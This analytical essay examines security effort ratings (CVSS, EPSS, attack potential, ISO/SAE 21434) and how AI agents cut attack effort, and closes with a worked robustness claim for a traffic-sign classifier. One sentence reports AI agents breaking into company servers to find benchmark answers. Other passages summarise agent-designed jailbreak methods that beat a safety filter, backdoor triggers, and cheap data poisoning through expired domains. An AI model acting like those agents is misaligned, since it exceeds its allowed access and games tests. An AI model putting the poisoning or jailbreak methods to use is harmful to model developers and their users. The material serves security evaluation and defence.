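CVSS is also one of the few schemes for which researchers have measured whether raters agree. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common kinds of flaws. The users disagreed about attack vector and user interaction, two of the four factors in E, and about scope, which concerns whether an attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component.

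*Consistency of CVSS*, a page from the researchers' university, FAU in Erlangen, reports that 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, and 68 percent of them, or about 40 people, gave different severity ratings. The 68 percent is a share of people, so the share of individual ratings that changed may be lower.

A disagreement about one factor can change the base score by a full point. Suppose a flaw lets attackers take over a computer when its user opens a malicious document. One rater might choose "network" because the document could arrive by email, while another might choose "local" because the attack starts when the user opens the file. With low complexity and no privileges required, E is 2.84 for the first rater and 1.83 for the second. If the impact is at its maximum, the base scores are 8.8 and 7.8.

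Martinuz and Ceravolo give an example of a CVSS score that depended on who assigned it. The flaw CVE-2025-68613 was published in December 2025. A week later it had a score of 9.9 from an outside provider, which put it in the top 5 percent. By day 30 the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, had rated it 8.8, and it dropped off the CVSS list. Over the same period its EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638. The government added the flaw to the catalogue in March 2026.

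Such differences may become more important, because NIST announced in April 2026 that it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number had supplied one.

In an experiment with 389 people recruited online, *Tool Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* found that giving raters software that highlights keywords didn't consistently improve their accuracy, although it could make them more confident. The software did help with some kinds of flaws and some scoring factors.

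Attack potential has more levels than E and relies more on estimates of things nobody has tried, such as how many weeks an attack would take, so raters may well agree even less about it. Certification bodies can reduce disagreement by sharing scored examples, but a study like Wunder and colleagues' would show how well that works.

### What the attack records can't test

A defender of CVSS can object that it was never meant to predict which flaws attackers will exploit. CVSS rates severity from expert opinion, so NIST (2022) tested the version 3 formula against the opinions of the experts who maintain it. Exploitation also depends on how many people run the software, what a break-in is worth and whether somebody has published an exploit. Engineers who rate a flaw when they discover it can't know most of this.

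The objection is sound for the score itself. A flaw can be very easy to exploit and never be attacked because hardly anyone has installed the program. The tests also mostly use the base score, which combines ease with impact, so they provide little evidence about E alone. To test E, researchers would have to give people the flaws and measure how long they take to exploit them.

The attack records are evidence against using the score as a likelihood. Many organisations fix flaws in order of their CVSS scores, and US policies have recommended the score as a measure of risk, as Allodi and Massacci point out. Manufacturers do much the same when they use an attack feasibility rating as a likelihood, but they have no attack records to check the rating against.

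EPSS can't supply such records either. According to Jacobs and colleagues, its sensors mainly monitor internet-facing systems and are less suited to detecting attacks on cars, medical devices or industrial equipment, or attacks that need physical access. Its data therefore can't show whether physical attacks deserve the "very low" rating that two of the car standard's methods give them.

### Converting CVSS into attack potential

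Companies with a Common Criteria certificate would benefit if they could calculate attack potential from CVSS. Under the EU's certification scheme, they should assess every newly published flaw that might affect a certified product, including how much effort an attack would take. Malacario and colleagues, who work for Italy's national cybersecurity agency, tried to automate this with a straight line:

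Attack potential ≈ 24.77 − 6.37 × E

They chose the line so that the highest possible E gives 0 points and the lowest gives 24, the top of the "high" band. They tested it on 20 flaws that a single evaluator at the agency's laboratory had found. The line gave the correct band for 12 of them, overestimated the effort for four and underestimated it for four. Another line, fitted to the data, also gave the correct band for 12 but could never produce a rating of "high".

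Random guessing among four bands would get about five right, so E contains some information about effort. But every underestimate would make a laboratory spend time on a flaw it could have accepted, and every overestimate could lead it to accept a flaw that should disqualify the product from certification. One person rated all 20 flaws, so the test also couldn't show what happens when raters disagree.

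E lacks most of the information that attack potential requires, which is a larger problem than the fit of the curve, which Malacario and colleagues hope to improve with more data. For example, an attack on the open debug port in Breier and Hou's examples needs physical access but has low complexity and requires no privileges or user interaction. Its E is therefore 0.91, which the line converts to about 19 points, but Breier and Hou gave it 3 or 4 points for an attacker with unlimited access. No curve can fix this discrepancy, because E ignores how long an attack takes.

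They also suggest using EPSS to adjust the result. A flaw's attack potential could then fall because attackers had become more interested in it, even if the attack was no easier.

### What a similar model would need for machine learning

Ordinary bugs in machine-learning software, such as a memory error in a library, get CVE numbers, and EPSS scores them like any others. Attacks on the model itself are harder to cover, because EPSS depends on a list of flaws that exists before the attacks happen and on sensors that record which of those flaws attackers try to exploit.

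MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes case studies of real attacks and of researchers' exercises. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, many of them accidents. Such collections show that certain attacks happen, but they include only cases that somebody noticed. Building a forecasting system like EPSS would also require data on comparable AI models that nobody attacked.

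It's also unclear what would count as one entry in a list of machine learning flaws. A software bug is the same in every copy of a program until the vendor fixes it, but a sticker that fools one sign classifier may fail on the next version, and researchers can keep designing new variants. Attacks would also be hard to record, since a car that misses a doctored stop sign detects nothing unusual to record.

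Companies that offer language models are in a better position because they can see the prompts people send. They could list known jailbreaks, record when users try them and forecast which ones will spread. Like the sensors behind EPSS, their filters would miss attacks they don't recognise. The companies would also need to pool their records, because each sees only its own users' prompts.

A smaller study could use Allodi and Massacci's design and compare attacked models with similar ones that haven't been attacked. It would need far fewer records than EPSS, but more than a few. Martinuz and Ceravolo had 11 exploited flaws in their 2026 group, too few to tell which of two scores was better.

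## When AI systems carry out the attack

Most of the ratings so far assume that people do the work, and red teams usually measure language-model safeguards in hours of human testing. AI systems can now do much of this work, so an attacker can buy computation in place of two of the five factors, expertise and elapsed time.

### Sixty hours against HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to resist quantum computers. NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

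Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical grids on which HAWK is based. He or she mostly gave the AI agents organisational advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Mathematicians already knew that such a symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently.

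For HAWK-256, the small key size, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same speed, the older attack would have taken about 28,000 years. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal. The French article *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reports that the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition.

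The ISO/SAE 21434 points can illustrate the change, although no car uses HAWK. In the left column below, the two years of review count as the time an attack on HAWK-256 takes.

| Factor | Two years of expert review | Anthropic's search |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25, very low | 4, high |

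Elapsed time accounts for 18 of the 21 points separating the two totals. On the standard's example matrix, the risk value of an attack with severe impact would rise from 2 to 5.

### Why the comparison is too simple

HAWK was open to review for two years, which isn't the same as how long anyone worked on it. Even the reviewers' total hours would be a censored result, like the hours spent on a red-team test that ends without a success.

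The symmetry was also there all along, so a lattice expert who happened to try the right idea in 2024 might have needed only a few weeks. In that case, the rating of 19 points would have been wrong from the start. As with the flaw in Infineon's chips, part of the apparent fall in effort may only correct an earlier overestimate. The rest reflects how much faster the AI agents were than people, which can't be worked out from this case because nobody gave human experts the same task and budget.

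People also break well-reviewed schemes without AI. Anthropic mentions SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST selection, which could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Companies also tend to publish their successes. Anthropic doesn't say how many schemes Claude examined without finding anything, so $100,000 is the cost of one success and may be well below the average cost per success.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, though, because Claude has had other results. Anthropic reports a practical attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, when it is weakened to 13 of its 24 rounds. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, and the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer. In December, Claude found a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice behind two current standards, although both standards remain secure, according to The Hacker News' *Claude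 AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026).

The right-hand column is therefore better supported. Someone with access to Mythos Preview needed at most 60 hours and $100,000 to devise the attack, and anyone can now repeat it with Anthropic's published program. Renting a suitable server for four hours costs perhaps $15 to $30, so repeating the attack costs thousands of times less than devising it did.

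Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Claude also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The search took about a week, but two researchers, who weren't cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident in the result. Nobody can run that attack, because it requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The attack on HAWK-256 was much easier to check because running it shows whether it recovers the key. AI agents probably reduce effort most for attacks like this one, where they can test each idea themselves.

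### AI agents against published defences

Defences against adversarial examples are easy to test in this way because a program can count how many altered images fool the model. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 come from researchers' own published code or other people's versions of it, and 24 are tidied-up versions from a student course. A defence counts as broken if the agent cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

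Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published newer results under the same title in July 2025.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

In the March version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the cheapest, and at its success rate, breaking a real-world defence cost about $4.

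Such an attack would score at most 4 points under ISO/SAE 21434, up to 1 for time and 3 for a proficient user. But the agents had the source code. If a product's code were confidential, the total would rise to 11, which is still "high" feasibility. If only a handful of employees could open the code, the total would rise to 15, which is "medium". The agents also changed image files directly, so the results don't show that they could design a sticker that works on a road.

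The defences that survived aren't necessarily strong. No model in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. A human attacker who knew that version wouldn't have had this problem. The models in the table are also more than a year old, so the percentages are best read as a minimum for current attackers.

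*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the harder task of inventing attack methods that work on many language models. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and had to beat them with the same amount of computation per attack. The attacks require full access to the target model, although the agents practised on unrelated models to develop the methods used on the Meta model below.

| Target | Best earlier method | Best method from the agents |
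|---|---|---|
| Safety filter from OpenAI, 40 dangerous questions | 48% | 80% |
| Meta model trained to resist hidden instructions, 50 tasks | 82% | 100% |

Because the computation was the same, this directly measures a rise in S(e), the chance of success at a given effort. The measurement doesn't include the effort of inventing the methods. Most of the progress came from recombining published ideas, and agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods. The results therefore still depended partly on human research, but that research is public, so an attacker doesn't have to repeat it.

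### Skill and speed in one purchase

Evaluators add points for expertise and for time as if they were separate obstacles, although a human expert usually works faster than a beginner. An attacker who pays for a capable AI model gets expertise and speed together, and can often save more time by running several agents in parallel.

In the HAWK illustration, 21 of the 25 points depend on whether the attacker can use such a model. The attack takes 4 points of effort with the model and as much effort as a human expert would need without it, so an intermediate score would not describe either attacker.

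Knowledge of the target may also become less useful as a separate factor. Evaluators give points for restricted design documents, but an attacker may not need them if an AI agent can work out the design from the finished program. O'Donoghue asks in his slides whether a rating for software attacks should count this kind of reverse engineering as part of the time needed, instead of scoring knowledge separately. That would avoid crediting a product for keeping its design secret when an agent can quickly recover it.

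The attacker's skill still makes some difference. In a July paper on frontier AI, ENISA (2026) notes that older models can achieve results comparable to the newest ones when skilled security experts use them. An evaluator may therefore have to score an attack more than once, for instance for a beginner with the best model and for an expert with an older one, and use the lowest total.

### No factor for money

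None of the five factors measures money. The smart-card scheme sorts equipment by price, and $100,000 would fall into its "specialised" class, but computation bought by the hour isn't obviously equipment. ISO/SAE 21434 has no clear place for such computation either. Under its point system, a $4 attack and a $100,000 attack can get the same score if both take a few days.

Evaluators could instead convert the money into working time. At $100 an hour, $100,000 would pay a specialist for 1,000 hours, or about six months. Six months scores 17 points, compared with 1 point for the 60 hours that actually elapsed. Both are reasonable readings of "elapsed time" for an attacker who can buy speed, and they lead to opposite ratings.

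Measuring effort in money allows a comparison with the attacker's gain. In a simulation, Anthropic had two models search 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, for unknown flaws. The models found two flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694. One of them, GPT-5, did this for $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, which leaves a profit of $218. If the price of computation halved, the profit would be about nine times as large. The effort score might not change, but many more people would have a reason to attack.

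Some attempts may have no human attacker behind them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, broke into servers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a benchmark. Anyone estimating the number of attacks from human motives would have left this one out.

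But cost is a poor substitute for the other factors. In the March version of AutoAdvExBench, the most expensive model, OpenAI's o1, cost about seven times as much per defence as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did worse on the real-world defences. Prices also change for commercial reasons, and an attacker with a stolen account pays nothing. Reporting the cost next to the score, together with the model and the number of attempts, would make more sense than adding another row of points.

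### The date and the model

AutoAdvExBench also shows how quickly a rating can go out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13 percent of the benchmark's real-world defences, and Claude Opus 4 later broke 30 percent of the same defences. Some of the increase may come from changes to the agents' tools, but a rating based on the older model would have overstated the defences' robustness within a year.

Published attacks have always made effort ratings out of date, but each one mainly helps people repeat that attack or carry out a similar one. A better model can make many products easier to attack at once, including products that nobody has studied. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that safeguards against AI misuse depend on assumptions about attackers' resources that become less reliable as agents improve.

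How hard an attack is also depends on who can use the model. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* notes that Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview publicly. Few people could therefore have repeated the search that broke HAWK in July 2026. ENISA expects that models anyone can download may reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. If they do, an attack that needed restricted access in mid-2026 will need only rented computers by mid-2027.

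A rating without a date and a model is therefore incomplete. "At least three months of expert work" could become "at least three months of expert work, or $50,000 of computation with the best model available to the public in December 2026". A reader in 2028 would then know what to test again. Buyers need this information because certification describes the evaluated version and configuration and doesn't show whether the product is secure today (Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*).

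### What evaluators have done so far

By late 2026, evaluators had recognised the problem but done more to adopt AI tools than to revise their point tables. ENISA's July paper describes an "economic devaluation of discovery", meaning that flaws are becoming cheap to find. One company told the agency that it had registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025, nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then about 500 a day once it used the newest AI tools. This is a single anonymous report, and many of those flaws may be hard to exploit. Still, even a small fraction of such an increase would make "months of expert work" a doubtful estimate for finding a software flaw.

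ENISA recommends European benchmarks for how well AI models can carry out attacks, with measures of exploitability and simulations of attacks that combine several flaws. It also wants national authorities to be able to evaluate products that contain AI. It doesn't propose any change to the attack-potential tables. ENISA (2025) lists as applicable the version of the smart-card tables dated 16 December 2025, seven months before the HAWK result.

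O'Donoghue's group at GlobalPlatform lists AI agents among its topics, but its draft levels still depend mainly on time and expertise, which computation can replace. Unless the group specifies which AI tools the attacker has, two laboratories could place the same attack at different levels.

A new project, ISO/IEC 25959, will apply attack potential to deep learning, with support from eight national standards bodies. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the programme entry for a talk at the annual Common Criteria conference, the editors are still writing attack scenarios. These include adversarial examples, poisoned data and threats from AI agents. The editors may later test their scores on a sample product. The project mainly treats AI as the target, so it could produce a separate point table for machine learning without settling how to score an attacker who uses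 AI.

Evaluation laboratories are trying the tools as well, and one presented examples from its own work at the same conference. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria* (2026) names reproducibility as a particular concern. If an agent can find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next, a second laboratory can confirm a reported flaw but can't easily confirm a report that found none.

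Outside product certification, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute had not planted a route for the models to find.

### What computation can't buy

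Even if an AI agent plans a hardware attack and analyses the measurements, a person has to do the physical work, such as borrowing someone's security key, opening its case or aiming a laser at a chip. Axel York Poschmann argues in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* that hardware flaws still demand specialist expertise. His argument is convincing for attacks where every attempt takes hours at a bench and may destroy a sample.

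The point tables give equipment and samples less weight than one might expect. ENISA scores the laser attack at 18 points: 7 for equipment, none for samples, and 11 for time and expertise. If an AI system halved those 11 points, the total would drop to about 13. A vulnerable chip that now qualifies for level 2 would then fail every level, even though the attacker would still need the laser bench and the chip.

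In ISO/SAE 21434, the most difficult access and the most specialised equipment add up to 19 points, so an attack that needs both but no time, skill or inside knowledge would be rated "medium". It can get a safer rating only if it also needs at least one of those three. Evaluators who expect skill to become easy to obtain while access and equipment remain scarce should give access and equipment more points.

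### Testing before release

Defenders can use the same AI systems, and they can start earlier. For example, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before anyone had deployed the scheme. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, has built and tested its own system for AI-assisted penetration testing. *Claudini* proposes automated attacks like its own as the minimum test for any new defence, which seems reasonable when they cost so little.

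An early start helps defenders only if their repairs hold. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* points out that a repair can stop the original exploit and still fail against a later one, so defenders also need to have the agents attack the repaired version. ENISA warns that small manufacturers may not be able to afford the newest models for testing, while an attacker needs only one capable model and one product that nobody has tested with it.

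The defender's advantage also shrinks with time. If ENISA's estimate is right, a manufacturer that tests with a restricted model may be 9 to 12 months ahead of attackers who depend on downloadable ones. That is long enough to repair software that gets monthly updates. But a car stays on the road for more than ten years, and some of its chips can't be updated, so its manufacturer has to design for attackers with models that don't exist yet. For those parts, a high rating based on the need for physical access or on a separate key in every car is likely to stay accurate longer than one based on time and expertise.

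## A robustness claim for a traffic-sign classifier, written with an effort rating

Suppose a car manufacturer wants to state how well its traffic-sign classifier withstands attack. The classifier and test results below are fictional, but the points come from the example table in ISO/SAE 21434.

The manufacturer would probably begin with the classifier's accuracy on images whose pixels someone has slightly changed. Most ways of evaluating threats to machine learning concentrate on this kind of technical robustness, according to *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025).

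### Why the size of a change doesn't measure effort

Each colour value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255. Researchers limit the attacker with a bound called ε. At ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every value by up to 8 steps, which people hardly notice. If f is the classifier, x an image, y its correct label and δ the change, then

Robust accuracy at ε = share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with all |δᵢ| ≤ ε

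A typical claim would be "94 percent accuracy on ordinary images and 70 percent at ε = 8/255". The bound is none of the five factors, and ranking attacks by ε can reverse their ranking by effort:

| Attack | Largest change to a colour value | Effort score and feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Slight change to the camera's data stream | 2/255 | 18–24, medium or low |
| Ready-made sticker on a tenth of the sign | up to 255/255 | 5, high |
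| Bag over the whole sign | up to 255/255 | 1, high |

The score for the data stream assumes an expert (6) who needs up to a month (4) and specialised equipment to tap the camera's cable (4), whereas someone covering the sign with a bag needs a minute at the roadside. The score is a range because ratings for access differ. Ud din and Ahmed gave 4 points to an attacker who has to record a car's traffic and write to one of its channels, while Kühr and colleagues gave 10 to attacks on images already inside the car.

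An attacker who can write to the camera's data stream also has little reason to stay within ε. They could replace the whole picture, unless a person or monitoring program compares it with the real scene.

Measuring size differently doesn't help. By number of changed pixels, the sticker is a smaller change than the digital one, which alters every pixel, but neither count measures how hard the attack is.

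### What a certified bound adds

Some claims about ε come with a proof. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard from ISO (2023), covers the use of formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. Such a proof can show that no change within ε will alter the label of a given image. Testers who only try attacks can't show this. The two approaches bound the true figure from both sides:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

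If the manufacturer can certify 55 percent of its test images and the strongest attack leaves 70 percent correct, robust accuracy lies somewhere between.

Within ε, the certified figure holds however much effort the attacker puts in, even if they have the model, a thousand experts or a future AI system. Unlike an effort rating, the figure doesn't go out of date when attacks get easier.

The guarantee covers only changes within ε to the images the manufacturer checked, and only for the exact network it analysed. It does not cover the sticker or the bag. A manufacturer could try to certify against stickers by proving that no change confined to a tenth of the sign alters the classifier's label. If it succeeded, it would need no effort rating for those changes, but it would still have to show that the proof applies to real signs in real light.

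A draft third part of the standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods instead. ISO says these methods are also for assessing robustness properties. But a statistical estimate depends on how the testers chose their samples, so a robustness claim should list proven results separately, with "any effort" in place of a score.

### Translating threat models into the five factors

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, list eleven kinds of access an attacker might have, from the complete training pipeline to an object in front of a camera. They criticise common testing libraries for measuring a model's resistance while ignoring the system around it. Most of the terms in such threat models fit under the five factors:

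| Term in the threat model | Factor | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the exact model | Knowledge of the target | 11 if it is strictly confidential, 0 if anyone can download it |
| Extracting the model from a spare control unit | Time, expertise and equipment | Points for the extraction replace those for knowledge |
| Querying the model | Window of opportunity and time | Depends on access and the number of queries |
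| Training a substitute model | Time and expertise | 0 for knowledge if suitable data are public |
| Printing a sticker | Equipment | 0 for an ordinary printer |
| Putting it on a sign | Window of opportunity | 1, because signs stand in public places |
| Adding training images | Window of opportunity and knowledge | 0 with open uploads, much more with internal servers |

Bitton and colleagues distinguish queries that return a probability for every label from queries that return only the decision. A driver normally sees only the decision, so an attacker who experiments with a parked car will need more queries. But at five seconds per picture, 10,000 queries take about 14 hours and 100,000 take about six days, and neither adds more than 1 point for time.

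Computing power is harder to classify. A graphics processor is equipment if the attacker buys it, but renting more processors mainly saves time. The evaluator should record the cost and count the computation only once.

In the proposal for ISO/IEC 25959, the planned standard on attack potential for deep learning, ISO suggests expressing the five factors partly in terms of computing time, the number of queries and how imperceptible the attack is. Imperceptibility doesn't fit well under any of the factors. A sticker that looks like graffiti may be as easy to make as an obvious one, but it may stay on a sign for months, while road workers would soon remove the obvious one. It is clearer to report, next to the effort score, how long an attack is likely to go unnoticed.

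### One sticker, three scores

Suppose the manufacturer's researchers use the confidential model to design a sticker that makes the car classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. To do the same, an outsider would need that model, an expert and up to a month. The effort score changes if a sticker designed on a public substitute model works as well, and it changes again once somebody publishes a pattern that others can print.

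| Factor | Expert with the confidential model | Expert with a substitute model | Follower with a ready-made sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22, low | 11, high | 5, high |

The follower gets points for time and skill because matching the size and colours of the sticker may take a few attempts.

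If the impact is severe, the substitute model raises the risk value from 3 to 5, although the classifier and its accuracy at ε haven't changed. The transfer attack is no harder in any factor, so the order of the two attacks by effort doesn't depend on the point table.

The manufacturer has to test whether a sticker designed on a public model works as well as one designed on its own classifier. Transfer attacks mostly failed in road tests by Wang and colleagues, so the manufacturer can't assume that every such sticker will fool its cars, but it also can't assume that secrecy protects them. Breier and Hou recommend treating knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from a spare part. Under that rule, the manufacturer would start from 11 points and need evidence to claim 22.

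### The improved claim

In the illustration, two experts spend a month looking for the most effective stickers. Others then drive past signs carrying the best ones and count how often the car reads the sign as a speed limit.

| How the testers obtained the sticker | Score and feasibility | Successes | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a published pattern | 5, high | 0 of 60 | 0% |
| Designed it on a substitute model | 11, high | 3 of 200 | 1.5% |
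| Designed it by querying a spare control unit on a test bench | 15, medium | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Designed it with the confidential model | 22, low | 70 of 100 | 70% |

The manufacturer could then write:

> As of 1 December 2026, printed stickers that take up to 13 points of effort ("high" feasibility) make the car read a stop sign as a speed limit in at most 5 percent of approaches. The attacker may use any AI model available to the public on that date. The figure is based on the strongest stickers found in a month-long search. The claim covers stickers that occupy up to a tenth of the sign and leave it legible to people. It applies to software version 4.2 with the standard camera, in dry daylight at up to 50 km/h. Attacks succeeded in about 30 percent of approaches at up to 19 points of effort and 70 percent at up to 24.

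The 5 percent figure allows for chance. If none of 60 independent approaches succeeds, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is 4.9 percent. If 3 of 200 succeed, the limit is 3.8 percent. The claim uses the highest rate within the band, as biometric evaluators do. Testers who find the best design by trial and error should measure its rate on fresh approaches, because it may have looked best in the earlier trials by luck.

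The last sentence of the claim matters as much as the 5 percent, because without it a buyer would not learn that the success rate rises twentyfold for an attacker who can reach 15 points.

The claim should also name the events that would require a new assessment. Breier and Hou list three for car hardware: a change in the design or in the attackers considered, a new secret or security decision that needs protection, and a published attack on the same family of components. For the classifier, the manufacturer could use these:

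- It changes the camera, the model, the training data or the software that tracks signs.
- Somebody publishes an attack that works on this classifier or a similar one.
- The model leaks, or someone extracts it from a control unit.
- Ready-made stickers appear online or on real signs.
- A new public AI model designs a sticker that beats the 5 percent limit in a repeat of the search.
- A year passes without any of these events.

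### The argument and what could defeat it

The claim depends on several steps, each with its own evidence and weak points.

| Step | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers found the strongest stickers within the effort band | The month-long search and its records | A better design, or a kind of attack within the band that they didn't try |
| Attacks with higher success rates take more than 13 points | Access controls and attempts to extract the model | A leak, a successful extraction or a cheaper way to query the model |
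| The measured rates apply on the road | 260 approaches within the band | Different light, signs or speeds |
| The attacker has no easier way to cause the same harm | An analysis of what the car does after each attack | Somebody covers the sign |

The search can't prove that no better sticker exists. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) concluded in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that adaptive attackers might get round any single defence published by then, and they recommended combining several measures. The testers should know how the classifier's defences work, even when the claim concerns outsiders, because attackers may learn this later.

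The search also doesn't cover the whole band. For example, an attack that takes an expert a week with specialised equipment would score 12 points, but the testers used only ordinary equipment for the attacks scored as "high". The manufacturer could test other combinations or limit the claim to attacks that need only ordinary equipment.

In this example, the query attack is the easiest way to disprove the claim. It scores 15 points only because the test bench adds 4 for specialised equipment. If an expert can get the same result within a month by showing pictures to the camera of an ordinary parked car, the score falls to 11. The highest success rate within the band then rises from 1.5 to 30 percent, which makes the claim false. The manufacturer should test this before publishing the claim.

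Another weak point is that the claim depends on the model staying secret. If the model leaks, the attack that needs it drops from 22 points to 11 and falls within the band, with its 70 percent success rate. AI tools could have a similar effect without a leak. If a layman with the confidential model could have an AI system design the sticker within a day, the attack would score 12 points, 11 for knowledge and 1 for access. Obtaining the model would be almost the only obstacle left, yet the rating would be "high".

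Putting a bag over the sign takes less effort than any sticker attack. If the harm is that the car fails to stop, the bag may do as much damage though it is rated at only 1 point of effort, and the manufacturer can't prevent anyone from using it. A buyer would then learn little about the risk of missed stop signs from a claim about stickers.

The two attacks may still have different consequences. A bag hides the sign from everyone, so other drivers may report it, while a small sticker that leaves the sign legible may stay in place for weeks. A car that knows from its map where to expect a stop sign might stop at a bagged one but trust a clear reading of a speed limit from a stickered one. The manufacturer has to test what the car does in each case. If the harm is the same, spending money on making the car slow down at unclear junctions will probably achieve more than spending it on resisting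 stickers, because slowing down protects against both attacks.

### The same claim for poisoned training data

Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that makes a model classify a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a 100 km/h limit. The sticky note is trivial to attach, so most of the attacker's effort goes into getting poisoned images into the training data.

Researchers commonly report the effort of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), for example, records the amount poisoned as a percentage. But a percentage is hard to convert into work or money.

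In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of poisoning ten collections of web images. Many such collections contain only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the registration of a web domain lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which contain about 400 million and 700 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the images in any one of the ten, depending on the collection.

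In LAION-400M, 0.01 percent is about 40,000 images, at 0.15 cents each. In COYO-700M, it is about 70,000, more than half of the 133,000 images in the traffic-sign collection that Schröder and Breier describe. Half of one dataset can therefore be about as many images as a ten-thousandth of another.

Poisoning the same percentage of the training data can also succeed against one model and fail against another. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

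Suppose 250 documents are enough to poison either of two models, one trained on a million documents and the other on 20 million. The attacker needs 0.025 percent of the smaller collection but only 0.00125 percent of the larger one. A claim that a model resists poisoning of up to 0.01 percent of its data could then be true for the smaller model, where that means 100 documents, but would be false for the larger one, where it means 2,000.

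The share of poisoned documents does matter for detection. If an inspector checks 10,000 documents at random and recognises every poisoned one, the chance of finding at least one of the 250 is about 92 percent in the smaller collection and 12 percent in the larger. This is another reason to report the number of poisoned items and the size of the collection separately.

The experiments with 250 documents don't show how many images it takes to poison a sign classifier. The manufacturer would have to measure that. Let N(e) be the number of images an attacker can get into the training data with effort e, and s(n) the success rate after training on n poisoned images. Then

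S(e) = s(N(e))

To estimate N(e), testers try to get harmless marked images past the same checks that outside contributors face. To estimate s(n), they train copies of the classifier with different numbers of poisoned images and test them on signs that carry the trigger. If 400 images get through within 13 points of effort, the manufacturer needs the success rate for 400. It should also measure the rate for perhaps 4,000, to see how much the success rate would change if the checks were weaker than they seemed.

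The claim could then read: "As of 1 December 2026, an outsider who spends up to 13 points of effort can add at most 400 images through the public upload page. After training on 400 poisoned images, the classifier misreads stop signs bearing any of the tested triggers in at most 5 percent of approaches." The claim would also include the version of the training process. The manufacturer would reassess the claim whenever it added a data supplier, changed its checks or started from a different pre-trained model, since an attacker could have planted a backdoor in that model too.

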